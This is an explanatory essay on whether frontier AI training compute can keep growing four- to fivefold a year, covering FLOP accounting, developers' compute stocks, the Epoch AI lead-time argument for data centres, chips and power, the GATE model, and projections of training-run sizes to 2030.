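# Why frontier training compute may stop growing: lead times for data centres, chips and power

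## Training compute, computing stock and lead time

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train one AI model. Training adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers using a large body of data, and every adjustment requires arithmetic. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is a single addition or multiplication. Developers do this arithmetic on AI chips, which perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. They keep the chips in data centres, which are buildings full of computers with heavy power and cooling equipment. For most of a decade, the training compute of the leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and the models have improved as it grew.

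People disagree about how long this growth in training compute can last. Some argue that it must slow, because each larger cluster of chips takes longer to plan, supply and connect to power, and because investors want to see what the last cluster earned before they pay for the next. Even if they are right, growth could slow for years without stopping, and AI progress would not necessarily slow with it, because models can also improve for reasons other than compute.

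### Counting the operations in a run

The training compute of a run is a product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's advertised speed that a training run achieves. Chips fall short of that speed because they spend part of their time waiting for memory and for each other. Large runs typically reach 30–50%, according to *Estimation*, a methods guide from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI.

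Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. Together, 100,000 of them could do 10^20 operations per second at peak, or 4 × 10^19 at 40% utilisation. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the 2024 training runs of xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used a similar amount, possibly 3 × 10^26 FLOP, on roughly 100,000 H100s.

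The figure of 10^15 operations per second for an H100 assumes that the chip stores each number in 16 bits. With 8-bit numbers it does about twice as many, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can double a run's FLOP count without using more chips or training for longer.

The total can also be calculated from the model's design, as about 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers) × the number of pieces of text the model trains on. Epoch AI prefers this method when the developer has published enough detail, because it avoids having to guess the utilisation, but developers often haven't. Epoch AI's 90% interval is a factor of 3 either way for its best-documented models and a factor of 31 for those it labels speculative, such as GPT-4, for which it had to work from secondhand reports. A growth rate fitted across dozens of models is therefore more reliable than the figure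 for any one of them.

Real fleets mix several kinds of chip, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because the conversion uses theoretical peak speeds, two fleets with the same total can do different amounts of work.

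### The stock and the single run

A developer's compute stock is all the AI computing capacity it has available at one time, whether it owns the chips or rents them, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's stock at about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

One training run uses a small part of a stock that size. The example above used 10 million chip-days, and OpenAI's end-of-2025 stock supplies about 620 million H100-days in a year, so the run would take less than 2% of a year's supply. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference, meaning running finished models for users. Most of the research half goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that are never released, rather than to the final training runs behind released models.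 Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final runs. For two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimate that final runs took 12% and 23% of this spending. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their shares of the operations performed are probably somewhat higher than their shares of spending.

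This gives a developer room to enlarge its runs faster than its stock grows. Suppose final runs take 10% of research compute, research compute grows 2.2-fold a year, and the developer wants runs to grow fivefold a year. The share then has to rise by a factor of 5 ÷ 2.2, or about 2.3, every year, reaching 23% after one year and 52% after two. In the third year it would pass 100%, which would require taking chips away from customers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, which set out the lead-time argument, estimated that OpenAI's stock grows 2.2-fold a year and forecast that a rising share would keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another one to two years.

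The 2.2 figure may be too low, because it came from OpenAI's spending, about $6 billion a year in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025, and a dollar buys more computing each year. Using the power capacity that OpenAI has since disclosed, Epoch AI finds that the company's computing stock roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At fourfold growth, the share needs to rise by only a quarter each year, and starting from 10% it would still be under 20% after three years. The same reallocation could therefore sustain the growth of training compute for either a couple of years or a decade, depending on how fast the stock is growing.

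A developer's computing stock can also grow faster than the world's if the developer takes a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their stocks each year while the world's triples, their joint share doubles in about two and a half years, so this can't go on for long either.

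### Four- to fivefold a year

Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models (highly cited, record-setting, historically important or widely used ones) had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Training compute for the ten largest models at any given time grew faster than this at first, then slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that growth may have slowed because early experiments were small relative to the hardware already available, while later ones needed large dedicated clusters.

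Training compute for the largest language models grew about fivefold a year after mid-2020, with a wide interval of 3.1 to 7.3. A rough check is to extrapolate from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, to GPT-4's release in March 2023. Fourfold annual growth would give 1 × 10^25 FLOP and fivefold would give 3 × 10^25. The estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25.

As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still estimates that the training compute of language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That means a doubling every 5.2 months and a rise of about 10,000-fold in all. Data on the leading companies' unpublished training runs have been thin since early 2025, so the estimate is less well supported for recent growth than for earlier years.

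Training compute grew because developers used more chips, faster chips and longer runs. Epoch AI estimates from 63 frontier models released since 2018 that the number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. Together these give 3.6-fold annual growth, a bit below the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measures directly, because many models lack one or more of the figures. On a logarithmic scale, chip numbers account for about 40% of the growth, run length for a third and chip speed for the rest. Utilisation may also have risen, by perhaps 1.1-fold a year, but only 22 of the models have data on it.

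Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied hardware growth in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, using a dataset of about 500 systems. The number of chips in leading machines and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Company-owned machines grew faster than public ones, at about threefold a year when measured in whichever number format ran fastest. Training runs also lengthened 1.4-fold a year, which together with the threefold growth implies that training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the agreement is reassuring but not decisive. They also found that the largest company-owned machines had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs required, which gives runs another way to grow without new construction.

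Lead times affect the three sources of compute growth differently. More chips need more buildings and power, while faster chips need new designs and factory capacity. Longer runs need only more time, but Epoch AI estimates that after about nine months, developers gain more by waiting for better hardware and methods than by continuing a run. Excluding the increase in run length, training compute has historically grown about 2.7-fold a year.

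Most other growth rates quoted for "compute" measure something other than training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. The computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Training runs can grow faster than either, at fivefold a year, for as long as the shares above can keep rising.

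### From commitment to working cluster

Building a new cluster starts with raising money. For the Abilene campus in Texas, which OpenAI uses, the builder Crusoe formed a $15 billion joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure (Converge Digest, *1.2GW AI Campus in Abilene Moves to Phase Two*). That sum excludes the chips, which Oracle owns. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a rule of thumb of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, made up of $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works.

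The developer then needs a site and permits. American data centres normally require building and water permits, and also an air-quality permit, if only because their backup diesel generators pollute.

Power comes from a grid connection, on-site generators, or both. Abilene, for example, pairs a 1.2-gigawatt grid connection with on-site gas turbines. A grid connection requires approval as well as construction. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT has to approve a large site's "initial energization", and under its 2026 rules a project that is not far enough through the process cannot receive that approval and must wait for a future study (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *ERCOT Approves Implementing New “Batch Zero Process” for Large Load Interconnections*, 2026).

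Construction runs from land clearing to a finished roof. Crews then fit out the interior, install racks of chips and wire them together. Epoch AI allows 150 days by default for this second stage.

Nvidia, Google and others design the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones and joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory, a fast stacked memory that comes mostly from three suppliers. Chips that arrive before the power does sit in warehouses, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Installation can be quick. In May 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave cited about three months from delivery to earning revenue, and by the end of that year it cited "within weeks". Training starts only after installation and takes months, and testing before a release takes more time.

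Much of this work happens in parallel. At Abilene, the first building was running while crews were still putting up later buildings and a larger substation. Adding up the stages therefore overstates the total lead time, and the slowest part tends to determine the completion date.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Lead time, in its ordinary sense, is the time from committing to a project until its capacity can be used. Epoch AI's lead-time argument uses a longer span, from planning a new AI model to deploying it, including the training run. The longer span is the right one for an argument about investors waiting to see returns, because a data centre that has just been connected to power has not yet earned anything from a new model. Most published figures cover a much shorter period.

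Abilene shows how much the choice matters. Of the dates below, the first two starting points come from CommercialSearch's *Crusoe Builds AI Data Center in North Texas*, the announcement date comes from Crusoe's own announcement (2024), and the rest come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

| Clock starts at | Date | To first building running (September 2025) | To all eight running (estimated November 2026) |
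|---|---|---|---|
| City's agreement with the landowner, Lancium | 2021 | about 4 years | about 5 years |
| Ground-breaking on the campus | end of 2022 | 2 years 9 months | nearly 4 years |
| Land clearing for the first AI buildings | May 2024 | 16 months | 29 months |
| Public announcement | July 2024 | 14 months | 27 months |
| First racks of chips delivered | June 2025 | 3 months | 17 months |

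Lancium first planned the site as a bitcoin farm, and the 200-megawatt substation that could supply the first two AI buildings dates from 2022. The figure of sixteen months from bare ground to a working building is accurate, but a good part of the slow work, listed in the early rows, was finished before that period began. A developer starting today on a field with no substation is unlikely to match it.

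Lead time also depends on which event counts as completion. Crusoe counts the first two buildings as energised within a year of June 2024, while Epoch AI has them fully operational in September and December 2025. The dates differ because a building can have power before it is full of working chips, and companies use the word "operational" for either stage.

Epoch AI puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data centre at about two years, measured from visible land clearing or construction until the campus reaches one gigawatt of total power. This excludes financing, most permitting and any earlier wait for a grid connection. Individual projects range from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Some of the end dates are partly assumed. For the later buildings of one Texas campus, for example, Epoch AI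 adds six months to the completion date in the state filing.

Lead times for chip factories are even harder to measure. Epoch AI counts from when investors can credibly signal that they will pay for the plant to some point between the first chips, most of which may be faulty, and full production. It concedes that the start and end points are both vague, though it says that lead times get longer with scale however they are measured. That may well be right, but showing it requires measuring small and large projects the same way. Timing a small project from land clearing and a large one from its first financing would make lead times appear to grow with scale even if they didn't.

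## The argument that longer lead times slow growth

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho (September 2025) set out the lead-time argument in *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch AI newsletter whose posts don't necessarily reflect the institute's views. They reason that nobody knows how much money a far larger model would earn, so investors will pay for a roughly tenfold increase in compute, see what it earns, and then decide whether to pay for the next. Each successive increase also depends on something that takes longer to build, so investors wait longer for each result and the developer's compute stock grows more slowly.

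### Scaling in steps

Investors have a reason to increase spending in steps because the sums are so large. Hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus, the largest AI cluster at the time, cost nearly $10 billion. Edelman and Ho estimate that a thousandfold increase would cost at least a thousand times as much, or about $10 trillion. An investor could instead pay for $100 billion of compute, then $1 trillion, then $10 trillion. This would raise the total by 11%, but if larger models earn too little, the investor can find out after spending $100 billion instead of $10 trillion.

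As evidence that investors are this cautious, they cite OpenAI head Sam Altman's attempt to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, which investors and chipmakers met with disbelief. So there is some limit to what people will fund in advance. But we can't tell from this episode how far below $7 trillion that limit is, or whether investors would insist on seeing results before funding a threefold or tenfold increase.

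Even if money were no obstacle, developers would also have a technical reason to increase compute in steps. They want to know how well a training method works at one scale before they commit a much larger cluster to it.

Growth depends heavily on the size of each step. If each result takes three years to arrive, an investor who scales up tenfold each time gets growth of about 2.2-fold a year. Threefold steps give only about 1.4-fold a year, and thirtyfold steps give about 3.1-fold. Edelman and Ho use tenfold steps as an illustration and give no evidence that investors choose steps of that size.

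### From rented chips to a new chip factory

For each level of spending by a single developer, Edelman and Ho name the main constraint and estimate its lead time:

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
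| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Developers can rent hundreds or low thousands of chips from cloud companies at a few days' notice. A thousand H100s running for two months at 30% utilisation perform about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the same order of magnitude as the training run for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Developers who need tens of thousands of chips tend to buy them, which takes longer. Meta waited six months for 10,000 A100s, the generation before the H100, and analysts reported waits of tens of weeks for H100s.

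The figures for buildings and power plants are judgements within wide ranges. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion campus looked likely to take four to five years. Edelman and Ho lean towards the low end for very large sites, because builders put them up in phases and some of the work can overlap. The largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years, and Edelman and Ho lean towards the low end here too, because they expect demand from AI to remove some past obstacles.

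Upgrading a chip factory requires new machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, which takes 12 to 18 months to deliver them. Installing the machines and getting most of the chips they produce to work brings the total to about two years. TSMC expected to need about three years to build its Arizona factory. Permits and preparation could add years to that, so the estimate for a new factory is four to five years.

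They conclude from these figures that lead time grows by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute. The new factory accounts for a good part of that growth. A straight line fitted to the midpoint of each row's range, leaving out renting, rises by nearly 1.2 years per tenfold increase. Leaving out the new factory as well lowers this to 0.8 years, or about ten months.

The last row may not belong on the same line. Edelman and Ho suggest that a $300 billion investment might require tens or hundreds of millions of chips, whereas TSMC made only one to two million H100s in 2024. But *GATE* (2025), which describes an Epoch AI economic model, puts the price of an H100 at roughly $30,000, so $300 billion buys 10 million at most. Cheaper chips could raise that number to tens of millions, but hundreds of millions looks too high. TSMC also serves the whole industry, so it can start building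 a factory before any one developer has placed an order. The factory's lead time holds the developer back only if TSMC also waits for proof of demand.

The post is also inconsistent about the rule. Its best guess is that lead times increase by "around a year" per tenfold increase, but a later passage on a weaker effect has them increasing by perhaps 4 months "instead of 8 months". The difference between 8 months and a year matters less than how the delays add up.

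### What an extra year does to growth

At 2.2-fold growth a year, a tenfold rise takes 2.9 years (log 10 ÷ log 2.2). If the lead time is a year longer at the end of that rise than at the start, the rise takes 3.9 years, and annual growth falls to about 1.8-fold (10^(1/3.9)).

Edelman and Ho apply their rule to OpenAI, which they estimated had over $15 billion worth of compute. Getting from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold rise, or 1.8 tenfold rises. At 2.2-fold a year it takes 5.3 years, which from September 2025 means about the start of 2031. They round this to "around 2030". The table gives the effect of different lead-time rules on that journey:

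| Extra lead time per tenfold rise | Time for a tenfold rise | Growth a year | Delay in reaching $1 trillion, counted once | Delay if it accumulates every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 years | 2.2-fold | none | none |
| 4 months | 3.3 years | 2.0-fold | 0.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 8 months | 3.6 years | 1.9-fold | 1.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 1 year | 3.9 years | 1.8-fold | 1.8 years | 4.9 years |

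Read plainly, an extra year of lead time per tenfold increase delays the trillion-dollar mark by a bit less than two years, to 2032 or 2033, but Edelman and Ho give about 2035. Their brief explanation is that each tenfold increase adds a year to lead times and that these additions "accumulate".

One way to arrive at 2035 is to add the longer lead time again at every step. Suppose the developer's stock used to grow 2.2-fold in one-year steps, and each step now takes a year plus all the lead time added since the start. The added lead time rises from zero at $15 billion to 1.8 years at $1 trillion, averaging 0.9 years. Over 5.3 steps, the total delay is 4.9 years, which gives a date of 2035 or 2036. Growth keeps falling under this assumption, from 2.2-fold a year at the start to 1.5-fold at $150 billion and 1.3-fold at $1 trillion.

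But the one-year step is arbitrary, and it doesn't fit the assumption that investors raise their investment tenfold at a time. With tenfold steps, there are only two waits on the way to $1 trillion, one a year longer than before and the other 1.8 years longer. The total delay is then 2.8 years, and the developer reaches $1 trillion in 2033 or 2034. The same rule can give anything from 2032 to 2036, depending on how the delays add up, so I would put little weight on 2035 in particular.

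The baseline growth rate has also risen. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. If each tenfold rise took an extra year, threefold growth would slow to 2.1-fold and fourfold growth to 2.4-fold. These cuts are proportionally larger than the one from 2.2-fold to 1.8-fold, because a faster-growing developer completes a tenfold rise sooner, so an extra year lengthens it by a larger proportion.

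### Ordering ahead and waiting for results

A long lead time alone does not slow growth. Suppose a developer has 1 unit of compute at the start of 2026 and wants clusters of 10, then 100, then 1,000 units. For simplicity, assume investors can judge a cluster as soon as it starts running.

| Lead times of the three clusters | When the developer orders | 10 units running | 100 units running | 1,000 units running |
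|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 and 2 years | 2026, 2028, 2030 | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 4, 4 and 4 years | every two years: 2026, 2028, 2030 | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 |
| 4, 4 and 4 years | after each result: 2026, 2030, 2034 | 2030 | 2034 | 2038 |
| 2, 3 and 4 years | after each result: 2026, 2028, 2031 | 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
| 2, 3 and 4 years | every two years: 2026, 2028, 2030 | 2028 | 2031 | 2034 |
| 2, 3 and 4 years | earlier each time: 2026, 2027, 2028 | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |

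If lead times are four years instead of two, a developer that still orders a cluster every two years gets each one two years later, but its capacity still grows tenfold every two years. If it waits for results from each cluster before ordering the next, capacity grows tenfold every four years, which is slower but steady. Growth keeps slowing only if lead times keep lengthening and investors wait for results, because the gaps between clusters then stretch from two years to three to four.

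A developer that keeps to a two-year ordering schedule while lead times lengthen is an intermediate case. Its growth slows once, to tenfold every three years, and then stays at that rate. The 1.8-fold figure is based on this case, whereas the 2035 projection requires a developer to act more like one that waits.

The developer can avoid the slowdown by ordering earlier each time. But it then has to order the 1,000-unit cluster in 2028, when the 10-unit cluster has only just started and the 100-unit cluster is two years from completion. Whether lead times slow growth therefore depends largely on whether any developer will risk ordering that early.

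Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described the risk in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview that Fortune (2026) reported in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had reached about $10 billion annualised. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so he had to decide in advance how much compute to order for that date. If he bought $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came to $800 billion, he said, Anthropic would go bankrupt. The same would happen if revenue grew fivefold a year, or if the growth came a year late. So he orders compute ahead of revenue, but only enough to support hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue.

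Judging by his numbers, lead times could also slow growth in a milder way. Over two years, tenfold annual growth multiplies revenue by 100 and fivefold growth by 25, so the hopeful forecast is four times the cautious one. Over three years, it is eight times. A developer that always orders for the cautious forecast will fall short by that factor if the hopeful one comes true. If the lead time is fixed, the factor stays the same and capacity still grows as fast as revenue. But each year added to the lead time doubles the shortfall, so capacity grows more slowly than revenue while lead times lengthen, even if the developer never stops to wait for results.

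Some investors have also lent money before seeing results. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that investors lent about $15.2 billion for five data centres for Anthropic before construction began. They relied on long leases and on Google's promise to cover part of the losses if the tenant stopped paying. Lenders are releasing the money for Anthropic's chips in about 16 stages, each of which depends on the delivery of equipment rather than on what the previous chips earned.

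### The contrast with the GATE model

In an economic model without delays or uncertainty, the optimal investment in AI can be larger than anything yet attempted. In Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) model, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI to give a representative household the best possible lifetime of consumption. In the default version, the planner knows exactly how much compute it takes to automate each share of human work. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the planner's best choice for 2025 is to invest $25 trillion in AI, about 24% of world output. The planner invests so much because workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, which makes reaching full automation sooner extremely valuable.

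Building quickly in *GATE* costs more, but takes no longer. Its cost formula can be rearranged to give the factor by which haste raises the price of new compute:

price factor = ((1 + a × r)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × r)

Here r is the compute added per year as a multiple of the existing stock, a sets how soon adding compute faster becomes expensive, and χ sets how steeply the price climbs. The paper considers values of χ above 2. With χ at 3 and a at one year, chosen only for illustration, adding compute at a rate of one existing stock a year costs 2.3 times the ordinary price, and at nine stocks a year it costs 37 times the ordinary price. The paper cites chip factories' construction times of 1.6 to 2.2 years as one reason for such steep costs. It therefore models lead time as a higher price, and a planner who pays that price gets the compute at once.

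GATE has an optional setting for uncertainty, which brings the model closer to investors who proceed in steps. The planner starts with several possible relationships between compute and automation. These are identical up to a certain amount of compute, after which the wrong ones level off, so the planner can rule them out only by training a model with more compute than that. Potlogea and Ho gave the planner a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. They also assumed that AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, which barely changed the result on its own. Together, the two changes cut initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion.

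So uncertainty alone does not produce small steps in GATE. The planner gets the compute for a larger model without delay and learns as soon as it has trained that model. GATE therefore can't be used to estimate how much caution would result if the planner had to wait three or four years for each lesson, the situation Edelman and Ho describe. They call the $25 trillion figure dubious and note that GATE does not explicitly model bottlenecks that have to occur in sequence.

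The earlier post, which Ho also worked on, is more sympathetic to the figure. Potlogea and Ho took it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they couldn't say why the gap with actual spending was so large. Their possible explanations include expected regulation and taxes, the cost of automating physical work, and investors' reluctance to depart from what others are doing. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a shorter introduction to the model, lists the immediate jump in investment among the model's unrealistic predictions. Because the gap has so many possible explanations, it is weak evidence for lead times in particular.

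### Ways to shorten the wait

Edelman and Ho raise several objections to their own argument. One is that investors might not have to wait for a new model if they could forecast its earnings. Better benchmarks could help them do so, as could scaling laws for economic productivity, which predict how much useful work a model will do from its training compute. Edelman and Ho don't answer this objection, which seems to me the most serious.

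Investors can already learn a lot from the revenue of existing models. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. This gave lenders new evidence years before the largest planned sites could be finished.

Phased building lets a campus earn money before it is finished, though the estimates in the table of lead times already allow for some phasing. Edelman and Ho add that builders may want to find the mistakes in the first buildings before repeating the design, so some of the work would have to happen in sequence.

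Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and they can pay more for speed, as the 122-day construction of Colossus suggests. A government could go further with a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It might also avoid the wait for revenue, if it wants compute for strategic reasons. Edelman and Ho reply that this depends on how much time extra money can save, and that there is little evidence on the question. They still expect lead times to stay long enough to cause a slowdown, but they offer no calculation to support this judgement.

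Automation could eventually speed up construction through robots, or through AI systems that improve project designs. The paper calls this very speculative. The automation would also have to arrive before compute growth slows to prevent the slowdown, and slower compute growth might delay the automation.

Other errors could mean the slowdown is worse than they predict. For example, their table leaves out the time needed to train enough workers for a large expansion of chipmaking. But they also think it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months. On the plain reading, growth would then fall from 2.2-fold to 2.0-fold a year, a change too small to detect given the uncertainty in most estimates of compute.

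### Slower growth without a halt

In this argument, longer lead times delay investors' spending on the next step but don't prevent it. Even in the version where delays accumulate every year, spending still grows 1.3-fold a year at $1 trillion. The number of tenfold rises completed then increases roughly with the square root of time, so it grows ever more slowly but never levels off. Growth would stop only if investors ran out of money or saw the results of one cluster and refused to fund a larger one. Either could happen, but longer lead times alone are not enough to cause it.

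Compute also grows faster than spending, because AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 1.8-fold annual growth in spending gives about 2.3-fold growth in compute, and 1.3-fold gives about 1.7-fold. Even on a flat budget, a developer's stock of chips grows for years. If the stock depreciates by 30% a year, the rate that *GATE* uses, it levels off at about 3.3 years' worth of purchases. Better chips would keep raising its computing power after that.

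Edelman and Ho allowed training runs one to two more years of fivefold growth because developers can give the runs a rising share of this stock without building anything. Epoch AI recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic gave a similar limit in early 2025 for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. They said they could keep up its growth for no more than one to two years before it reached the limits of their compute.

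Developers will also soon be unable to lengthen their training runs further. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the raw speed of the largest training systems was on course to grow about 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026. Multiplied by the 1.4-fold annual increase in the length of runs, this gives almost exactly the fivefold trend. Epoch AI expects runs to reach their nine-month limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. After that, developers would have to enlarge their training systems fivefold a year to keep the trend going. They would face this just as the one to two years that Edelman and Ho allowed come to an end.

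## Estimates of how large a training run could be by 2030

Another way to estimate when growth must slow is to extend the trend in training compute until it requires more money, chips or electricity than the world can supply. Lohn and Musser did this in *AI and Compute* (2022), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Epoch AI made a similar projection to 2030 in August 2024. Enough time has passed to compare both forecasts with events.

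### CSET's forecast of January 2022

In 2018, OpenAI researchers found that the training compute of the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser calculated what continuing this trend would cost at the rates Google charged for renting its AI chips. At those rates, training GPT-3 would have cost at least $1.65 million. A run that kept up with the trend would have cost $450 million by the end of 2021 and about $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, by May 2023. By June 2026, it would have cost more than the US economy produces in a year. Even if the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027.

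In Lohn and Musser's projection, the supply of chips ran out sooner. They estimated that 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year. By the end of 2025, a model on the trend line would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They knew that 35 million was rough and probably too high, but an error of a factor of ten moves the date by only about a year, because the trend rises tenfold in that time. If compute grows fourfold a year, the same error moves the date by 20 months (log 10 ÷ log 4 = 1.7 years), so later forecasts of this kind depend more on an accurate estimate of chip supply.

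Lohn and Musser also thought that managing the traffic between chips was arguably the main obstacle to building larger models. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, and each copy of Nvidia's Megatron-Turing model was spread across 280 chips.

They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest. It might already have broken, since GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for its release date.

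The trend did break, since extending it to the end of 2024 gives about 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP, more than 400 times the estimates for that year's largest runs. But training compute still grew four- to fivefold a year, enough to make the largest run of 2024 about a thousand times the size of GPT-3's. Most of the slowdown probably happened before the forecast, because Epoch AI's data show growth in the largest models slowing around 2018.

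Some of the more specific guesses look good in hindsight. Lohn and Musser expected training GPT-4 to take at least 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the current estimate. They also doubted that anyone would soon spend $13 billion training one model. Four years later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of a frontier run at about $500 million.

They inferred too much from the break. They expected future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and advised governments to prioritise talent over computing power. Their arithmetic ruled out elevenfold growth, but it couldn't establish which rate would replace it.

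### Epoch AI's four constraints

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. The largest runs in 2024 took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so six more years of that growth would bring them to 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow, assuming that a run lasts two to nine months and that one developer can get 10–40% of the available power or chips.

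| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, several sites linked together | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text, or their equivalent in images and video) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
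| Latency (unavoidable delays inside the computation) | not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Power is the tightest constraint. To estimate how much a 2030 run would need, Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 needs about 1.7 kilowatts once cooling and networking are included, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, training with 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to roughly 200 times Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts. If the run had to finish in 72 days, as Llama's did, it would need 17 gigawatts.

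American data centres had about 40 gigawatts of capacity. At 15% growth a year, they would have 90 gigawatts by 2030. Ordinary computing would need 60 of those, leaving 30 for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the best-supplied company would hold a third of this and could devote 80% of its share to one run, which comes to 8 gigawatts.

That is only a third more than the 6 gigawatts required, and the figure is the result of subtracting one large number from another, so a small change in either would change it a lot. If total capacity grew 10% a year instead of 15%, AI would have 11 gigawatts, of which the largest run could use 3. At 20% growth, the largest run could use 15 gigawatts.

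A 6-gigawatt run would also be too big for any campus that Epoch AI expected by 2030, so a developer would have to split it between sites. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible. Each site can work on its own share of a batch of data, and the sites need to exchange results only once per batch. The signals' travel time adds only about 0.11 seconds to each exchange, even around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre. Sending the results themselves takes longer, but developers can speed this up by laying more fibre, which is cheap compared with the chips.

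Epoch AI expected manufacturers to make 30–100% more chips each year, limited mainly by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Its central estimate was that there would be enough chips by 2030 for a training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

The estimate for data is the least certain. The indexed web holds around 500 trillion tokens of text, about 30 times the largest known training set of the time. Developers normally enlarge a model in proportion to its data, so 30 times the data supports about 900 times the compute. This would allow a run of up to 8 × 10^28 FLOP on text alone, and images and video could raise the limit. Epoch AI left out text generated by AI models. Such text might remove the limit, but using it would take a lot of compute.

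Latency matters only at much larger scales. A model has to process its batches one after another, and each batch takes some minimum time, so a run of fixed length can include only a limited number of them.

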